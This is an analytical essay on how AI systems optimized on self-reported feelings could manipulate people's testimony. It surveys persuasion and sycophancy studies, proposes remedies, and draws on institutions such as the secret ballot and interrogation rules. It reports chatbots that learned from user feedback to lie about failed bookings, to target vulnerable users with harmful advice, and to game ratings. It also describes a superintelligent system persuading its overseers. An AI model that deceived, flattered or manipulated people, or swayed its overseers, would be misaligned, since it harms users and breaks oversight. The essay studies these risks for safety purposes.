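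These experiments measured opinions or donations, so we can only infer that AI could change reports of feelings in the same way. Even the step from opinions to actions is uncertain. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to support and sign real petitions. They compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation in one study, and eight persuasion strategies in another. Those that most increased support for a petition did not reliably produce the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). If AI's effect on support predicts its effect on signing so poorly, we can't infer much from either about how it would change patients' ratings of their nausea.

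### Predictions that change people

A system might influence people just by predicting what they will do. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* with 1,305 people, most of whom faced a version of Newcomb's problem. They could take two boxes or only the second. The first held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when they chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

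When told that an AI's prediction determined what was in the second box, over 40% of participants took only that box and gave up a certain dollar. When a random device filled the box instead, 15% did so in the larger of two experiments and 26% in the smaller. Overall, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. There was no real AI prediction, and participants weren't told that the AI was accurate. In a set of imagined scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions.

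In another experiment, people played five rounds against an "AI" that made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it needn't mean that the predictions changed how people saw themselves. Accuracy rose mainly when the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes. Anyone who then took only the second box found it empty, which gave them a good reason to take both in later rounds.

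The rising accuracy is a warning for the hospital whatever the explanation. Its engineers check the system's estimates against patients' ratings. If patients see the estimate before they answer, the formula for their ratings implies that

r − p = (1 − a)(e − p)

If a patient's nausea is 7, the system estimates 4, and the patient's report moves halfway toward that estimate (a = 0.5), the patient reports 5.5. The system is wrong by 3 points but appears to be wrong by only 1.5. If patients simply copy the estimate, the system appears to make no error.

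### Influence in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. They used a language model to flag conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude.

| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
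|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |

The rates were higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness. If there were 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 a day. The researchers also think they undercounted actual harm, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and mention it.

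The chatbot distorted beliefs most often by agreeing too readily with what users already thought. These beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling, but they were also often about the users' own identity and abilities. A hospital system that did the same might make patients' reports less accurate in either direction, by agreeing with one patient that the nausea must be unbearable and with another that it is nothing. Patients might not object, since the chatbot's users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others.

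Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations seemed to become more common over about a year. But this trend came from conversations that users chose to give feedback on. Different kinds of people may have given feedback at different times, and a change in who responds can look like a change in what is happening to people.

### A much more capable system

Current AI may have had less influence outside experiments than these results suggest. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies, but that there is no evidence of this outside them. In experiments, though, models have become more persuasive. Earlier research suggested that language models were no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent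 models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, based on experiments with 19,145 people.

One likely reason for the gap is that people rarely spend 15 minutes letting a chatbot argue with them about politics. A hospital system wouldn't have that problem, because it asks patients how they feel every day and they can't easily avoid it. In the experiments with debaters, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but influence that lasted only until the patient filled in the form would be enough to lower a rating. The system could also change the scale or the time of day when it asks, which takes no persuasion.

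But none of these experiments tested whether someone in agony could be convinced that they were comfortable. The results from tired people who were given good sleep scores suggest that this would be difficult and might backfire. So there is fairly good evidence that even crude systems can change reports of mild or ambiguous feelings. It is much less certain how far a superintelligent system could change reports of intense ones, and extrapolating from political opinions won't settle the question.

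### Influence that makes reports better

Shielding people from all influence would also be a mistake, since people learn to describe their feelings from one another. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to keep them from doing so. Influence on how people describe their feelings can differ in a similar way. A nurse who asks "Is it your stomach, or are you dreading the next dose?" gives the patient a distinction to check against their own experience, while one who says "You're just anxious" tells the patient what they feel.

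Suppose a patient has been using "sick" for both nausea and dread. Once the system teaches them to rate the two separately, their reports can show which one a treatment makes worse. Some of the women with cycle-tracking apps also said they had become more aware of their moods. *MEM-STRESS* describes a more deliberate attempt, in which a language model wrote journal prompts for students based on data from their phones. The students reported that their mood and self-reflection improved over eight weeks, though this evidence is itself self-report.

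The hospital could test whether its new words help patients tell nausea from dread. It could give patients either an anti-nausea drug or a dummy pill, without telling them which, and ask them to rate nausea and dread separately. If the words help, the drug should lower nausea ratings more than dread ratings. If patients are mostly repeating what the system has led them to expect, their ratings should follow those expectations whichever pill they took.

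Even a better vocabulary makes old and new reports harder to compare. A patient who rated their "sickness" 7 last week and now rates their nausea 4 and their dread 6 may feel no different. The hospital could ask some patients to fill in both the old and new forms for a few weeks, to learn how their answers correspond.

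## Why would an optimizer be drawn to change the reports?

Suppose the hospital gives its system 10 units of staff time to spend on a patient, and scores it by how much the patient's comfort rating rises. Better care takes 5 units for each point, and the patient both feels and reports the improvement. The system could also reframe the question, for example by telling the patient that most people find this stage far worse. Reframing takes only 1 unit for each point of reported comfort, but the patient feels no better.

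| Units spent on care | Units spent on reframing | Rise in reported comfort | Rise in felt comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The system gets its best score by spending its whole budget on reframing. The patient then reports 10 more points of comfort but gets no relief, although the same budget would have provided 2 points of real relief. The system can do this without malice or any wish to deceive, just by choosing the highest score.

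In practice, some care takes few resources. If an anti-nausea tablet used half a unit and added a point, the system would start with the tablet, then switch to reframing once gaining another point through care took more than 1 unit. A hospital testing the system might therefore see real improvements at first. But as the system got better at persuasion, reframing would take fewer resources and the system would switch sooner.

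The system doesn't need a plan to change the reports. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a standard way of training language models, in which replies become more likely the higher they score. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours higher scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose 10% of the hospital system's replies reframe the question, and these score 1 point higher than the rest. Their share rises to 23% if β is 1, 69% if β is 3, and 94% if β is 5. If the system had never reframed the question before this training, the share would have stayed at zero.

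### A model of people who can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem more generally. Most alignment methods assume that a person has a single, fixed reward function, which gives a number to each thing the AI might do. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts:

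- the possible states of the world
- the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the AI
- a rule that gives the chances of each next state of the world and of the person, depending on their current states and what the AI does
- a reward function for each cognitive state.

They say an AI influences someone if it changes how likely that person is to go through one series of cognitive states rather than another, compared with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal way of pursuing it involves such influence.

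In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate the next one at +100. If the AI's score is the sum of Bob's ratings at each moment, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so by the third step its score is higher than if it had left him alone. The two versions of Bob disagree about what the AI should do. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

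They also prove a result for simple cases in which the AI can change someone permanently. An AI that maximises the sum of the person's ratings will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the ratings could average higher afterwards than they ever could without it. The hospital system might have to spend weeks persuading patients to use the scale differently, but every later rating would then be higher, and the gain would eventually exceed anything lost during those weeks.

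Developers who assume that preferences are fixed may still reward a system for influencing people, because their data come from people at particular moments. A video recommender is scored on the clicks of its current users, including people it has already changed. People usually rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

So whose evaluations should count? Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

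| Objective | Evaluations that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | The AI gains by changing people so that they give higher ratings later. |
| Final reward | The person's own at the end, applied to everything that happened | Earlier objections count for nothing. |
| Initial reward | The person's own at the start | The AI may hold people to views they would have outgrown. |
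| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for improving people's judgement, and may still influence them. |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | The AI may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Myopic reward | Only the person's immediate one | The AI is less capable, and may still use quick tricks such as clickbait. |
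| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and the AI may still influence people. |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's plan at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies. |

An AI can influence someone even while serving the wishes they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him, and he comes to hate the life he asked for.

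All eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use, even though the AI in the model knows exactly how people's evaluations change. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

The hospital's problem is easier in one way, because there is a fact about how sick a patient feels, even if there may be none about which version of Bob is right. If a patient's rating falls while the nausea stays the same, the new rating is misleading, whatever the patient now thinks of it. But the system learns about the nausea mainly through the reports it is changing.

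### Training on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly to news of an error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

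In another task, users asked a chatbot for advice about temptations such as drugs. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. When a chatbot trained this way wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not show how a model really reached its answer, but a hospital that relied on its system's stated reasons might find only concern for patients.

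These were small models, now several generations old, and the users weren't real. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied real users of Meta's chatbot, who could mark a message with a heart. They trained a model to predict which messages would get hearts, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. When they weighted hearts most heavily, users gave 28% more of them, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A hospital system that learned to do the same might end the conversation before a patient could mention dread.

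In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it, which is poor evidence that a model doesn't flatter if users like being flattered.

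Some researchers have trained models directly on reported feelings and consider the results a success. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had a language model play a person in distress and update an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. They rewarded a small chatbot for the final score. Its average on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to that of much larger models. The chatbot may have become more comforting, but the person in distress was simulated, and by default the same simulator produced the scores in training and in the test. Some of the gain could have come from learning what raised this simulator's scores.

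*EIBench* (2026) uses a similar method, but also gives each simulated user a score for how willing they are to trust and engage with the chatbot. Rewarding trust would be risky in the hospital, because patients who trust the system more may be more willing to accept its estimate over their own feelings.

A 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues helps explain the flattery. They examined publicly available reward models, which developers use to score replies during training. On roughly 30–40% of the questions they tried, these models gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with a user's false belief than to replies that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the others. So optimization can also make a model more honest, if the scores favour honesty. They suspect that scores favour agreement most when the person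 who asks the question also rates the answer, as patients would in the hospital, but they haven't tested this.

A reward model meant to favour honesty may not reliably do so. Sharma and colleagues tested one that developers had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred replies that could distort a user's beliefs or choices.

But most flattery may not come from optimizing for approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

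This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues fairly well, since imitation can supply the habits that optimization then amplifies. It also means that a hospital's system could still soothe patients into reporting more comfort than they feel, even if the hospital removed their comfort ratings from the system's objective.

### Changing the objective

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer a version of their chatbots that aims at long-term well-being, including less regret and more progress towards people's goals. They accept that such outcomes are hard to observe, and that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Optimizing for the long term discourages tricks that people later resent, but it can also make permanent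 influence more worthwhile, as Carroll and colleagues proved. For example, a patient who has learned to call severe nausea "a 4" may never report regret.

Another remedy is to score the system by how people would have reported their experiences if it had not influenced their reporting. If e₁ is how a patient feels under the system's care, and f₀ is the reporting function the patient would have had without that influence, the score is f₀(e₁). Reframing changes only the reporting function, so it doesn't raise the score, and the system scores highest by using its 10 units on care.

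To calculate this score, the system must know both how the patient feels and how they would have described it. Reports alone can't reveal either, though patients who had never dealt with the system might help the hospital estimate the reporting function. The system also needs a definition of being left alone. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, and that even asking about a preference helps shape it. They would regulate AI's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. The hospital could perhaps use ordinary nursing as its baseline, but nurses influence patients' answers too. The score would also give the system no credit for teaching a patient to tell nausea from dread.

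Designers could instead forbid the system to use influence as a means to its goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with a robot and a person who blocks its short route by standing on a riverside path. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The paper's method treats the person's position as "delicate" and scores the robot as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains the robot nothing, so it takes the long route.

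In the hospital, the delicate thing would be how patients turn what they feel into a rating. The system could raise ratings by relieving nausea, but would get no credit for any rise that came from changing how patients describe it. Separating the two would require a causal model, which is difficult because reassurance that eases nausea can produce the same rating as reassurance that only changes the answer. The method also removes the reward for influencing reports without adding a penalty, so the system would have no reason to avoid distorting them by accident.

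Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a reply's score if it agrees with a false belief. This works only if something can reliably detect such agreement, and they warn that a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The chatbot that stopped lying about bookings and started discouraging trips did something similar.

The most appealing remedy is to have the system aim at how patients feel and treat their ratings as evidence of those feelings. Reframing would then waste the whole budget and spoil the evidence, so the system would have a reason to keep reports accurate. But it would need to know how reports relate to feelings and which reports its own words had already affected. Its developers would also have to give it this aim, and if they trained it by rewarding better ratings, the ratings would become its target again.

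Companies already use weaker versions of this idea. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a chatbot in public use. The developers judged predictions of users' reactions too easy to exploit as a direct reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking possible replies. But choosing the highest-ranked reply is also a form of optimization, and Shapira and colleagues showed that it can increase flattery too.

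Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release a new model. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated with real hearts at 0.95, but the developers hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. If a hospital tried a hundred versions of its system and kept the one with the best ratings, it would be optimizing for ratings even if no version did so itself. It would be safer to investigate when ratings are bad, without taking good ratings as proof that patients feel better.

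## How do existing institutions protect testimony from pressure?

Other powerful parties stood to gain from influencing what people say before the hospital system did. Landlords have wanted votes, detectives have wanted confessions, and drug companies have wanted patients to report feeling better. People have built institutions to restrain each of them, with mixed success.

### The secret ballot

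Before 1958, each political party in Chile issued its own ballot papers, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes how this affected the inquilinos, permanent farm workers who lived on large estates. They were better off than migrant labourers, but a landlord could throw them out. Landlords mostly supported the right, and their workers voted the same way. The economist David Ricardo had complained of the same thing in Britain in 1824: "It is not he who has the vote, really and substantially, but his landlord".

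In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Landlords could still threaten their workers, but they could no longer check how those workers voted. Baland and Robinson compared the elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right's share of the vote fell by 30.3 points in places with many inquilinos (tenant workers on estates) and by 16.2 points in places with few. The right was losing votes everywhere as the Christian Democrats grew, so the difference of about 14 points is a better estimate of secrecy's effect. Bellemare, in *Land and Politics*, quotes a later paper by the same economists, which found that land prices fell by about 26% where these labor arrangements were common, apparently because buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

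A secret ballot protects voters from pressure only if they believe it is secret. *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2013) reports a national survey in which 25% of Americans did not believe their choices were secret. Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019), in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, found such doubts even among people who vote by post from their own homes. In a survey experiment in Mexico, described in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, Ascencio and Chang (2025) found that receiving goods from a candidate lowered people's confidence in ballot secrecy. They argue that this helps explain why politicians still buy votes they can't check, since voters who think the buyer will find out have a reason to do as he asks.

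Reassuring people about secrecy can help. Before the 2010 American elections, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters explaining how officials keep ballots secret (*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*). Turnout rose among people with no record of voting, but the letters seemed to make no difference to the rest. A hospital that kept patients' ratings private would likewise have to convince patients that the ratings were private.

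Sometimes people can work out a vote without seeing it. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) mentions a party operative in Argentina who said he knew how his neighbours had voted by whether they could look him in the eye afterwards. Published results can be more revealing than that. If everyone in a small group votes the same way, anyone who knows who belongs to the group knows how each of them voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give the number of voters whose choice we should expect a group of N people to reveal:

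E[R] = N Σ wₕᴺ

Here wₕ is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group supports candidate h, and the sum runs over the candidates. If 70% of people support one of two candidates, a group of 5 reveals 0.85 votes on average, a group of 10 reveals 0.28, and a group of 22 reveals fewer than 0.01. In Maricopa County, Arizona, publishing every anonymous ballot from 2020 would have revealed at least one choice by 3,492 of the 2,089,563 voters, or 0.17%, but anonymity is much weaker on a ward with five beds.

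The secret ballot also leaves everyone free to persuade voters. It stops a landlord from punishing a worker for a vote, but he can still get the vote he wants by changing the worker's mind.

### How questioning produces false confessions

Police questioning can change what people say, and occasionally what they believe. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) cites an American registry of more than 3,600 people cleared after wrongful convictions, 13% of whom had confessed. In a newer European registry of 136 cases, 37% involved false confessions.

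Many innocent people confess because they want to sleep, go home or avoid a harsher punishment, even though they know they are innocent. Others come to believe they are guilty. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a lie detector test, which they said was infallible. He began to doubt himself. Later he said that it really looked as if he had done it, and eventually he had a vivid false memory of cutting her throat.

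A patient who rates their nausea a 4 to please the hospital system is like a suspect who confesses in order to go home. A patient who comes to believe that the nausea must be a 4 is more like Reilly, except that Reilly was wrong about something in the past, while the patient can still feel the nausea.

In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a key they had been told to avoid. None of them had pressed it, but 48% signed a confession. When someone posing as a witness said she had seen them do it, 94% signed, and many came to believe it. Murder suspects would presumably hold out better, since it is easy to hit a key without noticing. But in a 2009 experiment, researchers showed people faked video of themselves taking money they weren't entitled to in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most believed they had done it.

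Sympathy can have a similar effect. A detective may suggest that the crime was an accident or that the victim was partly to blame, and suspects tend to infer that they will get a lighter sentence. A review of experiments found that this tactic multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.61 compared with direct questioning. False evidence multiplied them by 2.88. Participants in one study considered the sympathetic approach respectful and harmless, even though they inferred leniency from it.

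American courts exclude confessions that police obtain by violence, threats or explicit promises of leniency, but seldom those obtained by psychological pressure. Since 1969 the police have been allowed to lie to suspects about the evidence. They must tell suspects in custody that they may stay silent and have a lawyer, but roughly 80% or more give up these rights. In an experiment with a mock crime, 81% of innocent participants gave them up, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide, which suggests that a protection people can decline may fail those who need it most.

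Since 1986, police in England and Wales have had to record interviews, allow suspects eight hours' continuous rest in every 24, and give vulnerable suspects access to an "appropriate adult" who can advise them. These rules alone did not stop the pressure, because officers still aimed to get confessions and often used the same tactics as before. In 1992 a new national training programme, PEACE, taught them to seek accurate information instead, and later studies of recorded interviews found less confrontation.

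Recordings matter because false confessions can be convincing. Of 66 false confessions by people whom DNA evidence later cleared, 62 contained accurate details of the crime that the public did not know. Police had revealed some of these details by asking leading questions or showing suspects photographs of the scene. A juror who reads only the final statement may take the details as proof of guilt, while a recording of the whole interrogation can show who mentioned them first. A patient's vivid account of nausea that comes in waves would likewise be weaker evidence if the hospital system had suggested that description.

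### Consent and undue influence

A suspect who waives the right to silence gives consent, as does a patient who joins a drug trial. The Nuremberg Code requires that consent to an experiment be free of force, fraud, deceit and duress. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, distinguishes coercion, a threat of harm made to get someone to comply, from undue influence, an excessive or improper reward or other overture made for the same purpose. An offer that is acceptable to most people may be undue if the person is especially vulnerable. If a hospital let patients go home early for rating themselves comfortable, it would not be threatening them, but their ratings would be very weak evidence of how they felt.

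Researchers must tell people what a study involves and make sure they understand it. The experiments on suspects' rights suggest that understanding does not always protect people, because innocent people tended to give up their rights even when they fully understood them. This is a good reason for an ethics committee to review a study beforehand instead of leaving volunteers to protect themselves.

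The Belmont Report says it is impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. Ethics committees can usually manage without a precise line because they look for familiar things, such as large payments or doctors recruiting their own patients. The idea of undue influence would be harder to apply to a system that offered only very good arguments.

### The Istanbul Protocol

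A prisoner who reports torture may still be in the custody of the people they accuse. The United Nations' *Istanbul Protocol* (2022) is a manual for investigating and documenting torture. According to Physicians for Human Rights' *Istanbul Protocol*, the original 1999 edition was the first set of international guidelines for the medical documentation of torture, and it enabled doctors to examine alleged victims and testify on their behalf. REDRESS's *Anti-Torture Experts Launch Updated 'Istanbul Protocol'* (2022) reports that more than 180 experts from 51 countries contributed to the current edition.

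The manual's principles require investigators to be independent of the suspects and of the agency the suspects work for. Officials who may be implicated must lose any power over the person complaining, the witnesses and their families. A doctor examines the person in private, with their consent and without guards in the room, and then judges how well the physical and psychological findings fit the person's account.

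A lack of injuries doesn't show that the account is false. As Kassin and colleagues mention, American police once beat suspects with rubber hoses. These seldom left visible marks.

People don't always need to make a formal complaint before someone independent takes notice. DIGNITY, a Danish anti-torture organisation, helped write a chapter for health workers who notice signs of torture, for example in an emergency room or during a prison visit.

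The weak point is what happens after the medical report. States that have joined the UN Convention against Torture have a duty to investigate, but the state that receives the complaint is often the one the prisoner is accusing, and even an excellent report can't make it prosecute its own officers.

### Deciding what to ask

Powerful parties can also influence testimony by choosing the questions. A drug company gains if patients report feeling better, and it usually proposes the questionnaire. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug, and its guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) recommends that companies involve patients as collaborators when they develop a new measure. Under this guidance, interviewers should ask patients what they think each question means and how they arrived at their answers, and developers should keep transcripts and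 a record of every change to the questions.

Researchers used to say that a questionnaire had "content validity" if it covered every important part of what it was supposed to measure. The FDA no longer uses the term but still asks for evidence that a questionnaire does this. A hospital form with no question about dread could fail that standard.

The FDA also tries to keep other people from influencing patients' answers. It says children should fill in their own forms, without help, whenever they can. It discourages relatives from answering as if they were the patient, and prefers that they report behaviour they can see, such as scratching. Because expectations can affect ratings, it recommends trials in which neither patients nor staff know who is getting the drug. Even changing the period patients must remember, from one day to seven, may in effect create a new measure. If the results are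 sound, the company may be able to describe the benefit on the drug's label.

This FDA guidance isn't binding, and it explains how to build a good measure without testing how often companies' measures mislead. But the FDA asks to see interview guides and analysis plans before companies use them, which makes it harder for companies to choose the questions after seeing the answers.

Governments have a similar conflict of interest when they measure how their own citizens are doing. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, close to 90% of its members collect data on life satisfaction. Its current guidelines (OECD 2025), which update the 2013 edition, recommend three core questions and cover wording, answer scales and where questions go in a survey. A shared standard makes it easier for outsiders to notice if a government rewords a question in a bad year.

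A standard questionnaire is of little use if ministers control the people who process the answers. Under the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, adopted in 1994, statistical agencies should choose their methods on professional grounds, keep individuals' answers confidential, and use them only for statistics. In 2007, by contrast, Argentina's government intervened in the national statistics office and replaced staff who worked on the price index. For years afterwards, official inflation was far below private estimates, and in 2013 the International Monetary Fund formally censured the country over its data. Economists could detect the problem because they could collect prices themselves. If the government had falsified life satisfaction figures instead, they would have had to survey people again.

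### What these institutions have in common

Few of these institutions do everything in the table, but each function protects against a different kind of failure.

| Function | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A questioner independent of the interested party | Torture investigators do not work for the accused agency. | Detectives who presume guilt press harder, and innocent suspects then sound guilty. |
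| Protection from retaliation | Implicated officials lose their power over witnesses. | A landlord evicts a worker for voting the wrong way. |
| Privacy | Voters all use the same official ballot paper. | Workers must ask for their party's ballot in public. |
| Questions tested with the people who answer | Patients explain what they take each question to mean. | A form leaves out what bothers patients most. |
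| A complete record that nobody can alter | Police record the whole interrogation. | A jury mistakes details that the police supplied for inside knowledge. |
| Consequences that follow from the answer | Votes decide who governs. | A government files a torture report and does nothing. |

Privacy and a complete record can conflict. Elections separate voters' names from their ballots, while a recorded interrogation keeps the suspect's name and words together. Kuriwaki and colleagues argue that every way of reporting election results trades some privacy for transparency. The conflict is smaller if the record mainly covers what the questioner did. For example, a hospital could record everything its system said to patients while hiding individual ratings from the system.

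### Overseers as capable as the people they restrain

All these institutions depend on overseers who are roughly as capable as the party they restrain. A judge watching a recorded interrogation can recognise a veiled threat because judges and detectives have much the same idea of what frightens people. An FDA reviewer can spot a leading question because the company's staff know few tricks that the reviewer doesn't.

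Even between equals, people who try to tell whether someone is lying are right only about 54% of the time, according to research that Kassin and colleagues cite, and training doesn't improve this much. If a superintelligent system had talked with a patient, a judge might watch the whole recording and see only a kind, ordinary conversation, with no way to identify the sentence that changed the patient's answer.

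The secret ballot depends less on anyone noticing manipulation, because it keeps a landlord from knowing how his tenants voted. But this protects them only if he is bad at guessing. If 19 of 20 people in a group vote for the same candidate, anyone who sees the total can guess each person's vote with a 95% chance of being right. A landlord could guess this well only where nearly everyone agreed, but an AI system that predicted people well could do so for almost any patient, and then neglect those it expected to complain.

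Even then, patients' ratings might stay honest if the system never saw them and acted only on its predictions, because a patient would gain nothing by writing a lower number. But patients would have to understand this, and many voters doubt that their ballots are secret even when they are. The system might also infer what someone had written from how they behaved afterwards, as the operative in Argentina claimed to do.

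A superintelligent system could also undermine the independence of investigators. An accused agency has trouble controlling an outside investigator, partly because its officers are no better at persuasion than anyone else. A superintelligent system might persuade the nurse who asks the questions, or the engineers who read the records, as easily as it persuades the patients. Economists caught Argentina's false inflation figures because the government had no influence over the prices they collected, but people checking on a superintelligent system might be able to consult only one another, and the system could have talked to all of them.

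## What would protect human testimony to a superintelligent system?

If a superintelligent system could persuade its overseers as easily as its patients, relying on anyone to notice manipulation would be risky. A safer design would keep some people and records out of the system's reach and compare them with the rest.

The hospital could adapt much of this from existing practice. People have seriously proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and companies have begun to try it. The other additions in the table are suggestions extrapolated from clinical trials, elections and complaints procedures.

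| Part of the design | What it builds on | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A separate body asks the questions | Outside evaluators, torture investigators | Its staff do not use the system they are judging |
| Reports from before exposure | First measurements in clinical trials | Copies that the system cannot alter |
| Unexposed panels | Control groups | People who have no contact with the system |
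| Several vocabularies and methods | Tests of patient questionnaires | Teams that do not share wording |
| Rights to refuse, revise and complain | Rules on consent, EU complaints | Old answers stay on file beside new ones |
| Advocates for people who cannot speak | The "appropriate adult" in English police stations | At least one advocate whom the system has not reached |
| A duty to act or answer | Elections, public inquiries | Plans that the hospital writes before it sees the reports |

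### Who asks the questions

If patients' answers are used to judge the system, someone other than the system should collect them. A separate survey office could write the questions, choose whom to ask and when, and keep the answers. This would stop the system from sending every survey in the evening, when the morning dose has worn off. The office would need its own funding, so that the hospital couldn't cancel its contract after a month of bad results.

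AI companies' first arrangements with outsiders show how incomplete this kind of separation can be. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report. A survey office would be in much the same position if it knew only what the hospital system told it about patients.

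Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish findings based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

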